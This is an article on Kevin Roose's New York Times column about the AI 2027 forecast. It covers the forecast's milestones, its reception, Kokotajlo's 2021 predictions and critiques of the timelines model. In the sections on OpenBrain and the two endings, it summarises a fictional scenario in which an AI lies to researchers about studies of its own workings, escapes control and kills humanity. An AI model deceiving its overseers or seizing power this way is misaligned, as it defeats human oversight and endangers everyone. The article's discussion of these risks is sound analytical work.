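# Kevin Roose's New York Times Article on the AI 2027 Forecast

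## What the article reported and how it was received

The New York Times published "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead", a column by Kevin Roose, on 3 April 2025. Roose is a technology columnist at the newspaper and co-hosts its podcast Hard Fork. The column is about AI 2027, a scenario that went online the same day and follows artificial intelligence (AI) almost month by month until late 2027, when it surpasses people at every intellectual task. The Star, in Malaysia, reprinted the full column as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), crediting the Times and labelling it "Opinion".

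AI 2027 comes from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. In June 2024, Roose reported in the Times on a group of OpenAI insiders, including Kokotajlo, who made that complaint publicly.

The column's other main figure is Eli Lifland, an AI researcher who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to the biographies in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Of the three other people on the forecast's byline, Roose names only Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Lifland described who did what in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision. Thomas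 Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy, joined about six months later. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked out the forecasts for computing power and security. Alexander spent the least time on the project and rewrote several drafts so that people would want to read them.

### From the opening scene to the whiteboard

Roose opens the article with a scene set in 2027. Chinese spies have stolen American AI secrets, the White House is preparing to retaliate, and engineers at a leading laboratory have found that their models are starting to deceive them. He tells the reader only afterward that a nonprofit in Berkeley imagined all this.

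Roose compares AI 2027 with two earlier texts about the near future of AI, both of which he treats as manifestos: "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and "Situational Awareness", a report by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. AI 2027 is a scenario forecast, a single concrete story in which each period is the authors' best guess at what would follow from the last. Roose calls it "rigorously researched science fiction". He writes that the group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions, then brought in Alexander to turn them into a narrative. He also quotes Kokotajlo's one-line summary of the forecast, in which AI agents are "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

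Early in the article, Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, says he was unimpressed by the forecast. Roose himself calls some of the group's views extreme, citing Kokotajlo, who told him in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. That was Kokotajlo's personal estimate from the year before the article, not a result of the scenario. Lifland told AXRP that many of the authors were close to 50% on a narrower question when they wrote AI 2027, namely whether an AI that had escaped human control would go on to kill everyone. He said his own estimate is lower. Roose adds that Kokotajlo and Lifland both have ties to Effective Altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and some of whom have given dire warnings about AI for years.

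Against this, Roose notes that some large technology companies are already planning for a world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he calls a fuzzy term for roughly human-level AI. He adds that earlier predictions which once sounded mad, such as machines passing the Turing test, have come true, and that Kokotajlo got a number of things right in a 2021 blog post.

The column centres on Roose's visit in late March 2025 to the group's office, a small room in Constellation, a Berkeley co-working space where several AI safety organisations have desks. Kokotajlo wrote the forecast on a whiteboard as four milestones, SC > SAR > SIAR > ASI, and gave Roose a rough date for each.

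### The four milestones

Roose explains each abbreviation in a sentence. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the scenario's research supplements, gives the exact definitions.

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder (SC) as an AI that can do the coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, only faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's top coder. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same conditions for all AI research, including the choice of experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the skill gap between its median and best researchers, measured on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) meets a similar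 standard in every cognitive task.

| Milestone | Date Kokotajlo gave Roose | Date in the scenario | Central estimate of the time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | Early 2027 | March 2027 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap at all) | 5 times |
| SAR | Mid-2027 | August 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
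| SIAR | Late 2027 or early 2028 | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| ASI | A "short hop" later | December 2027 | – | 2,000 times |

Coding comes first in the forecast because it is easier to teach. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments, which takes what they call research taste, and carrying them out, which is largely programming. An AI can learn programming from a huge stock of existing code, and a computer can check whether a new program passes its tests much faster than anyone can tell whether a research idea was good. There is also a commercial reason, as Kokotajlo told the Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The AI companies are already concentrating on automating coding ahead of other jobs.

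The forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would write code about a hundred times as fast as people do now. Research as a whole would speed up only about fivefold, since experiments still need time on scarce chips and people still have to decide what to try. Even so, in their simulation the next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, arrives about four months after the superhuman coder, instead of the roughly four years people would need to get there. The superhuman AI researcher then speeds research up further, and so on. This loop is called an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI ability once AI systems do the work of improving AI.

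Roose explains this loop plainly and, for a newspaper column, well, but two details are off. He presents the SIAR as the stage at which AI can automate its own research and development, whereas the supplement places that one step earlier, at the SAR, where the big acceleration starts. The "short hop" from SIAR to ASI is also by far the longest step on the whiteboard when measured by the research it requires. The supplement's central estimate is that human researchers would need 95 years for it, with an 80% interval of 2.4 to a million years. The step is short only if AI is by then doing research hundreds of times faster than people can. An interval that wide means the length of the step is close to unknown, and since December 2025 the supplement has included a note saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

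Roose doesn't hide how far off all this looked in the spring of 2025. The AI tools of the day, he writes, could barely order a burrito through the delivery service DoorDash without getting stuck. (The same errand appears in the scenario's own first chapter, as an example of what companies advertise in mid-2025.)

### OpenBrain and the two endings

The story is set mainly at OpenBrain, a company the authors invented to avoid singling out a real one. In Roose's summary, OpenBrain builds Agent-1, which automates much of the company's engineering and helps build Agent-2, a better researcher. By late 2027, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week and threatens to go rogue.

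The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes a good deal more between the steps Roose reports. In early 2026, OpenBrain's use of Agent-1 makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. In February, Chinese agents steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the American president responds with cyberattacks that do little damage. Agent-3, which Roose skips, arrives in March and is the superhuman coder from the whiteboard. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed.

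OpenBrain's AI then becomes misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend, and begins plotting to achieve them. Researchers discover that it has been lying about the results of studies into its own inner workings, apparently because those studies could expose it. Someone resigns and leaks a memo describing the warning signs to the New York Times. With China only a few months behind, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to continue or slow down.

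The AI 2027 scenario splits into two endings, and readers of the website choose between them. The AI Futures Project summarizes both endings on a separate page. Roose's column describes the scenario as ending roughly where this split occurs.

In the race ending, OpenBrain continues developing its AI. The AI cites competition with China as a reason to deploy it everywhere, including in the armed forces. It directs a rapid build-up of robots and factories, and once these can sustain it without human help, it releases a biological weapon and kills everyone. Lifland dates this to 2030.

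In the slowdown ending, the United States pools its computing power and lets outside researchers in. OpenBrain switches to a design whose reasoning people can still read, which lets it catch misalignment as it appears. The resulting superintelligence is loyal to a small committee of company leaders and officials, who use their power in ways largely good for the world. China's AI is still misaligned in this ending, but it is weaker and agrees to cooperate in return for a share of deep space.

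The column's largest omission is the second ending. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly because they worried a single one would make them look more confident than they were, and a reader of the column might get that impression. The second ending is also less comforting than its name suggests. The team tried for some time to write a version in which people could take longer than two or three months to solve the alignment problem, but could not make one seem realistic. Even the good outcome therefore depends on luck, and it leaves a handful of people in charge of the future. Roose did not tell readers about the danger of such a concentration of human power.

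The article did hint at both of AI 2027's endings. Roose asked Kokotajlo what life would be like in 2030, and whether there would be humanoid robots in the streets of Berkeley or anyone would have a job. Kokotajlo looked out of the window and said he wasn't sure. If things went well, he could picture most people living much as before, while robot factories in special economic zones nearby made everything they needed. If things went badly, perhaps the sky would be full of pollution and the people dead. "Something like that," he added. The scene gives the impression that he was improvising, though he and his colleagues had just published long answers to the same question. The robot zones also appear in the race ending, where they build the industry that allows the AI to do without people, so they are not a sign that things went well.

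Roose knew about the endings. Eight days after the column, Kokotajlo was a guest on his podcast. In Hard Fork's *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025), the hosts described the two buttons on the website and asked why there were two. Kokotajlo replied that the team had first written the race ending, which it thought most probable, and had found it "depressing and sad". They would have liked to add a range of outcomes but had time for only one more. Roose may have left the endings out of the column simply for lack of space.

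A smaller omission concerns dates. Roose quotes "2027 or so" without mentioning that Kokotajlo's even-odds date had already moved to 2028.

Roose closes the column with his own view. He warns that dramatic predictions can slide into apocalyptic fantasy, and that a gripping story tends to leave out duller futures, such as one in which AI causes little trouble. He agrees that powerful AI systems are coming soon, but doubts that progress will be smooth or that skill at coding will carry over to everything else. Still, he thinks this kind of forecasting "is worth doing", because if powerful AI is close, people will need to start imagining some very strange futures.

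### The launch and its audience

As part of the same launch, Alexander presented the scenario to his own readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He was franker about the timing than the column, and suggested that readers treat the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile, which the team did not feel safe ruling out. He and Kokotajlo also gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Alexander compared his role in the interview to that of a Hollywood actor who sits beside an aid expert so that people will listen to the expert.

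On the 11 April episode of Hard Fork, Roose said that he had phoned a number of people inside and outside AI research while writing the column, and that one prominent researcher had taken the scenario for an April Fool's joke. That reaction was harsher than anything he printed. Four days later, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), an episode of the Lawfare podcast, brought the scenario to a legal and policy audience. The host, Kevin Frazier, asked straight away for the best and worst cases, so listeners heard about both endings within minutes.

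On 15 May the Times published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Kokotajlo said he now guessed 2028, and Douthat called the extra year of human civilisation "very exciting". The next day the newspaper ran an article titled "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". UCSF NeuroAI Lab's short post *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) puts one headline above the other and calls the articles "radically contrastive". The Times took no single line on AI 2027, and Roose's qualified sympathy was one of several positions it published. In June, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) described Kokotajlo as having leapt into the limelight.

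In a blog post a few weeks after the launch, the AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to its website and 166,000 views of the Patel interview. Team members had also given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. The post lists Hard Fork among the team's appearances but does not mention Roose's column. It doesn't break down where the visitors came from, and the column, the blog post and the Patel interview were all part of the same launch, so there is no way to tell how many readers the Times sent. Later accounts are looser with the numbers. The project had counted visitors, and many visitors to a very long web page do not read it, but Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, wrote that more than a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks. By 2026, Rodriguez and Cox put the number at "millions".

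Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and mostly positive. The name drew more attention to the timing than the team had foreseen. He thought this was good on the whole, because many readers came to take seriously the possibility that powerful AI could arrive quickly, though some fixed on the year 2027 itself. He was disappointed by the rival scenarios that people sent in, which were less exciting than the team had hoped.

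Rodriguez, and later Rodriguez and Cox, also name the American vice president JD Vance as a reader. Vance spoke to Douthat for the same podcast a few days after Kokotajlo did. In Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), he says that he "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he had not listened to the episode. He does not name AI 2027, but Douthat had just brought up his previous guest's prophecies of imminent doom, and that guest was Kokotajlo, so there is little doubt that he meant it. He did not say how closely he read it or whether Roose's column had led him to it. Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's committee faces the same problem when it has to choose between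 the two endings.

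## Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast as evidence

Roose offers one reason to take Kokotajlo seriously as an AI forecaster. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", and a number of his predictions "proved prescient", according to Roose's column as reprinted in The Star. Roose gives no examples and mentions no predictions that failed. He adds that Kokotajlo became convinced he was good at this kind of forecasting, which is Kokotajlo's opinion and not necessarily Roose's.

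AI 2027 relies on the same record. The AI Futures Project lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario, though Kokotajlo and his co-authors also admit that the 2021 post "got many things wrong". Alexander made a stronger claim in Astral Codex Ten, writing "He got it all right", but then qualified it by listing three errors. He also placed the post two years before ChatGPT, when the gap was under sixteen months. Roose's sentence is more modest, and it is true, but it omits how many predictions there were and how the others turned out.

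### A history written one year at a time

Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like* using the method he later used for AI 2027. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued this way to 2026. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and wrote the piece for a workshop on such "vignettes". He posted it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI.

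Kokotajlo was not confident in the forecast. He had to make a lot up, and several times he kept something he found implausible because he could think of nothing better. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should produce their own story from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate.

In the story, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, is obsolete by 2022, and people pay for chatbots that are fun but erratic. In 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue recoups the cost within a year or so. In 2024 companies refine their models instead of building bigger ones, and the largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Some systems write notes to themselves as they work but still get distracted. By 2025 it is fashionable to let models run longer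 before they answer, in what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, systems of AI components that pass work to one another. AI also learns to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts do. In 2026 the same kind of training produces AI assistants that finally work.

Much of the post is about politics. America and China fight over chips in 2024 with export controls and tariffs, while new factories ease the chip shortage. Governments, campaigns and companies use AI to influence public opinion, and by 2026 the internet has split into territories with their own censorship and propaganda. One of them is a "Christian Coalition" set up by Mormons, with its own email and social network. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, which have learned to discuss their own feelings in whatever way users reward. World economic growth has not sped up.

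*What 2026 looks like* ends before AI takes over. In a comment on the story, written after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo explained that the takeover happens in his unfinished draft for 2027. He had found that part difficult and confusing to write, so he posted the earlier years first. He suspected that many readers who thought such things were decades away had agreed with the story without noticing where it led. Anyone judging AI 2027 by the older forecast therefore has no published account of the takeover years to check.

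### The grading of 2025

In February 2025, several weeks before AI 2027 appeared, a LessWrong user graded the forecast's first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). The grader picked out 35 claims that could reasonably count as predictions and gave each a correctness score from 0 to 2 and a difficulty score. The scoring took about an hour and was mostly intuitive, with an occasional web search. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who had not checked them all carefully. Lifland was by then writing AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, so the grading was not fully independent.

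| Year | Fully correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong | Total | Share fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The bottom row here is the sum of the yearly rows. The post's own total line lists 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33, but gives the total as 35. A commenter noticed the error but incorrectly gave the right total as 37. The post's average correctness score is 1.43 out of 2, slightly higher than the 1.34 that the rows give. These errors reflect how quick the exercise was, but they don't change the overall picture much.

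The share of fully correct predictions falls every year, as one would expect of a story in which each year builds on guesses about the year before. But there are too few predictions to show how fast accuracy falls, and one more fully correct prediction in 2024 would have brought that year level with 2023. Some of the decline may also come from a change in subject matter. The 2024 chapter has long passages on propaganda and censorship, and the grader had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical claims had held up better than his claims about society.

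It is also hard to say what a good score would be. The grader mentions Isaac Asimov, whose predictions averaged 0.82 for correctness in an earlier study, but calls the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. Other people's 2021 forecasts for the same three years would be a better comparison.

### Kokotajlo's own review

In 2026, Kokotajlo went through the whole post with Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate", but she also pressed him on the failures.

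His best prediction was the order in which the technology would develop. He told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was. Developers can train a model that predicts text to hold a conversation, then train it to write at length to reach a better answer, which people now call chain of thought, and then set several agents to work together. AI developed in roughly this order and at roughly the times he gave, though he said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He also correctly predicted American chip controls, but they came in 2022, two years earlier than in his story.

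Kokotajlo's largest miss was on propaganda. He said he had "basically missed this", and that in 2021 he had extrapolated from technology companies whose moderation then leaned openly to the left. He also said the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone realising it. That may be so, but if the prediction could come true without anyone noticing, it is weak evidence of his forecasting skill.

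Kokotajlo was also wrong about chip factories. Collier pointed out that nearly all the new ones were late and that the shortage got worse. She asked whether people who expect fast progress in AI tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, noting that he had predicted no self-driving cars and had, if anything, underestimated how many people would use chatbots. One bad forecast about factories doesn't settle the question, but it is relevant to AI 2027's race ending, in which robots and factories multiply fast enough for the AI to do without people.

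Kokotajlo's mistake about games may be more instructive. He expected agents to emerge from training on games such as Diplomacy. An AI called Cicero did play Diplomacy well in 2022, but the agents of 2025 came from training on mathematics, coding and web research. He was about right on when agents would arrive but wrong about how they would be trained. A similar mistake would matter more in AI 2027, because its whole acceleration starts with AI that can code and then learns to do the rest of AI research.

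Some of Kokotajlo's remaining correct predictions are weak evidence of skill. For example, he was right that the economy would not have taken off by 2026, but most forecasters expected the same, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Other predictions are worded so loosely that readers disagree about whether they came true. The grader counted the forecast of no substantially bigger models in 2024 among Kokotajlo's three most impressive, but Collier treated it as a partial miss because companies did train some bigger ones. The grader listed the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 as one of the two that seemed furthest off, though not especially bad, while a commenter thought it was exactly right. One of the 35 graded claims is simply that in 2022 "the hype is building". Kokotajlo also gave no probabilities, so nobody can run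 the usual test of a forecaster, which is to check whether the things he thought 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

### How far the record carries over

Collier told Kokotajlo that she found parts of AI 2027 implausible, and asked how much his earlier success should persuade her. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. The new scenario was easier to write in one respect, because it looks fewer years ahead, but it covers more technological change. The 2021 story goes from text predictors to chatbots, then to chain of thought and agents. AI 2027 adds very large groups of agents working together, AI that keeps learning while in use, new kinds of model and finally the intelligence explosion.

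He had made a similar point on LessWrong to Thane (2025), a commenter who found AI 2027 rather ordinary compared with the older post. Kokotajlo replied that the new scenario also follows fairly normal trends for about two years, and then "things go wild". He would regard it as a huge achievement if the scenario looked as accurate in 2029 as the old post did in 2025. By his own account, then, the record of the 2021 forecast supports the first part of AI 2027 much better than the second.

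Many people had views on the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember Kokotajlo's post partly because its predictions did well. Anyone who starts from the successful forecasts will find a forecaster with an impressive record, even if everyone was guessing. Kokotajlo himself mentioned people at OpenAI and Anthropic who had expected AGI by now, and journalists might be writing about one of them instead if progress had been faster.

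*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts to show that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, forecasters who overreact to signals make extreme predictions more often, so they are also more likely to be right when a rare extreme event happens.

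Kokotajlo's record consists of dozens of predictions, not one spectacular call, and the grader found them slightly too cautious about what AI would be able to do. (His early predictions erred the other way. He admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those the public could use.) He also told Thane that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had thought the 2021 post "seems about right". If well-informed people shared his view, a lucky guess is a less likely explanation. But it also means that some of his advantage came from watching the right trends when few others were, and many more people watch them now. Kokotajlo didn't see this as an objection. He said that paying attention early and then making basic extrapolations is the best way he knows to make unusually good predictions.

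A good record in one field may also be a poor guide to another. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. So Kokotajlo's record on AI is probably better evidence about AI 2027 than a general forecasting record would be.

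In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) concludes that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 post held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not, except for the one about chip controls. Nardo argues that extending a steady trend works for AI capabilities but cannot show how the public will react to a warning or whether America and China will negotiate. AI 2027 needs both kinds of forecast. The 2021 record gives some support to its account of how AI agents improve, but very little to its account of what the White House, Beijing or OpenBrain's committee would do.

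Collier also said that she is more sceptical of any forecast the further it departs from what has happened before, because at almost any moment in history it would have been correct to predict that you were not about to live through an Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo answered that people are bad at judging which claims are extraordinary, and suggested comparing how crazy the 2021 story would have sounded in 2021 with how AI 2027 sounds now. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the scenario because it resembles science fiction, but it doesn't make an intelligence explosion likely, since many stories that sounded crazy in 2021 have not come true.

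Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet the AI Futures Project that, as of April 2028, AI 2027 would prove less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like". If the new scenario is as accurate as the old one, the team wins $800; otherwise Kulveit wins $100. Some combination of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AI systems of the day will judge.

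The team is risking $100 to win $800, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is about 11%. Kulveit needs to be at least 89% sure to expect a profit. So Kokotajlo could accept the bet while thinking that AI 2027 would probably do worse than his old post. The blog post announcing the bet jokes that the team is "basically giving money away to Jan", which on these terms would be true only if the team's chance of winning were below 11%. The outcome will also depend on how the judges treat lateness. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress on their quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026. A judge who credits the right events in the wrong year, as with the chip controls, would rate AI 2027 higher than one who goes by the dates.

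## The experts' objections and the forecasters' replies

Ali Farhadi is the only outside expert quoted in Roose's column, and he gets one sentence. According to the reprint in The Star, he said he was all for forecasts, but that this one "doesn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence" or in how AI is really developing. Roose doesn't explain which evidence Farhadi found missing, and the column includes no reply from the AI Futures Project.

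Roose had gathered more criticism than he printed, and Kokotajlo faced some of it on Hard Fork a week later. His answer to the researcher who had taken the scenario for an April Fool's joke was "Go write your own damn scenario then." The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that they are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed by the end of the decade. Kokotajlo argued that if they do, any honest account of what follows will sound outlandish, and that a story that sounds normal must assume that progress stalls. He thought this was possible, but not the most likely outcome.

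This is a good answer to someone who rejects the scenario only because it sounds strange, but it gives no reason to expect superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo supported that timeline by citing METR, a research organisation that gives AI systems and human experts the same research problems and compares the results. He expected AI to handle eight-hour problems on its own within a year or two. He also appealed to the authority of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who he said had read a draft and supplied a quotation to the effect that everyone should read the scenario and that it was plausible. Bengio is more careful in his endorsement on the AI Futures Project's website. He highly recommends the scenario and thinks such writing can help people notice important questions, but he adds that "nobody has a crystal ball" and does not call the story plausible.

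### What a detailed critique found

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the kind of criticism Farhadi had only hinted at. After reading both the code and the write-up, titotal criticized the timelines model, the research supplement that estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that everyone agreed the critique was high-quality.

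The simpler of the model's two methods extends a trend that METR had found in AI time horizons. METR times people on coding tasks, and an AI's time horizon is how long a task can take a person before the AI's success rate falls below a set level. The forecasters guessed how long a superhuman coder's horizon would have to be and extended the trend until it reached that length.

The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave 45% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. An endless series of these doublings would take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. One critic, Peter Johnson, said that on this model even "a sloth with an abacus" would soon reach AGI. Another, titotal, pointed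 out that the starting point makes no difference, since an AI that began with a horizon of a nanosecond would reach an infinite one on the same day as an AI that began with fifteen minutes.

The forecasters replied at length in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They wrote that doublings should get easier as the AI becomes more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This answers the sloth objection but doesn't support the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each took only 5% less, the same calculation would give 90 months.

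They also defended the idea that the curve bends upward. An AI that is better than people at every coding task, however long, has an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. They now think this kind of curve deserved more than 45% of the weight. But the argument shows only that the curve must bend eventually, and the forecast depended on it bending by about 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape may be one of the method's biggest limitations. For a later version of the model, he relied mainly on his own sense of how much difficulty increases with task length, and partly on fitting past data.

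The forecasters also hadn't checked the model against the past before publishing it. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI tools had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been without AI, because of a bug. In the model, AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once there is a superhuman coder, and the code interpolates between the two. Lifland had meant it to interpolate the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point, but it interpolated the whole factor, which gives 3.06. Fixing this alone made the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder nine months later.

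In other places the code and the write-up did not match. The write-up of the second method fits a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph the team had shared widely to illustrate the forecast did not come from the model either. Titotal also drew six curves that each arguably fitted the data but put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The team liked this last part so much that they said it would have been at home on their own blog.

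The forecasters admitted to "important limitations and a few outright errors" and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. With Lifland's settings, the corrections moved the first method's median arrival date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters consider this normal for a young field, but the change was large, and it came mostly from two outside critics after the scenario had reached its audience.

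However, the story's date didn't depend on these calculations. Kokotajlo and his colleagues set the story in 2027 because that was his median when they began writing. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines supplement came late in the project and mainly explained their reasoning. The bugs therefore don't refute the scenario, but readers who took Roose's phrase "rigorously researched" to cover the date overestimated the research behind it. Farhadi's remark is too sweeping, since the team did use real measurements, but he was largely right about the date, which rested on informed judgement.

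The two sides still disagree about what such a model is good for. In titotal's view, people should not base life decisions on a shaky model, as some readers of AI 2027 had done. Lifland answered that nobody can avoid making some assumption about when AGI will come. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, would pay heavily now for benefits spread over a whole career, and ignoring AGI would in effect mean assuming it is far away. He would rather use a flawed model together with intuition than intuition alone. That is reasonable as long as people can see how flawed the model is, but in this case an outsider had to show them.

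### From coding to everything else

In the column, Roose himself questioned whether skill at coding would carry over to everything else. David Autor, an economist at MIT, had made a similar point in an email that Roose read out on Hard Fork. Autor thinks language models are an extremely powerful version of one part of human thinking, and that strengthening this part will not supply the missing ones. He does not believe that "swimming faster and faster allows you to fly", though he does expect AGI eventually.

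Kokotajlo said he agreed. The superhuman coder in AI 2027 is similar to today's models but has far more training on long tasks, and it is not AGI. The basic approach then changes several times during 2027 before the AI becomes superintelligent. He said this stage, which takes about a year in the story, could easily take five years, or two months.

Autor and Kokotajlo disagree more about how quickly someone will develop the skills today's models lack than about what those skills are. In the scenario, people and superhuman coders develop them together within months. That could happen if the obstacle is a shortage of working code, but faster coding helps much less if the obstacle is a shortage of good ideas.

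Lifland gave two reasons to expect the skills to carry over. First, an AI that can manage long and varied research projects must be good at planning and at noticing its own mistakes, and these abilities are useful almost everywhere. Second, an AI that learns from very few examples could quickly pick up whatever specialist knowledge it lacked. He admitted that the team had not justified this step thoroughly in its supplement because "we didn't get around to it". This gap is serious because everything in the story after the summer of 2027 depends on the step.

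He also questioned whether coding is such a special case. A short program is easy to check, but a project that takes months has many vague intermediate stages that are hard to judge. Training an AI to do such projects may therefore be about as hard as training it for other long and messy work. If so, a superhuman coder would have many of the skills that Roose and Autor think it would lack. But it would be much harder to build, and its builders would have no superhuman coder to help them.

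The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who goes by Philip, thought that the team had underestimated the gap between test scores and real work. Lifland replied that the forecast does allow for such a gap. Philip answered, in a response the AI Futures Project quoted in its round-up of criticism, that the forecast ignored two of his four concerns and assumed away a third. One of these concerns was that some knowledge belongs to specialist firms or exists only in the heads of leading researchers, who have good reason to ration it. He expects AI that is brilliant overall but has odd weaknesses that only specialists can fix. He also objected that the team's time-horizon forecast requires success on only 80% of tasks, which he considered far too low for work such as autonomous cyberwarfare.

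### The bottleneck argument

Roose also doubts predictions of smooth, exponential progress with no major bottlenecks. The blogger Steve Newman turned this doubt into a precise argument in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If five days of work in a 100-day project cannot go any faster, the project still takes five days even when the rest takes no time, so it can go at most 20 times as fast. If a share *s* of the work stays at its old speed, the limit is 1/*s*.

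AI 2027 needs a speedup of far more than 20 times. According to the team's summary of Newman's argument, the forecast fits about a century of human research into roughly a year, at about 250 times the normal speed. At that speed, no more than 0.4% of the work could stay at its old pace. Newman gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI can't help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at its old pace, and research can go at most 100 times as fast. He pointed out that besides running experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check for safety, and that some of this will be harder to automate than the rest.

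Kokotajlo and Lifland had partly anticipated this. They wrote that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research, even if each experiment took as long as before to carry out. Newman responded that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late, and that research has many parts besides choosing experiments and carrying them out.

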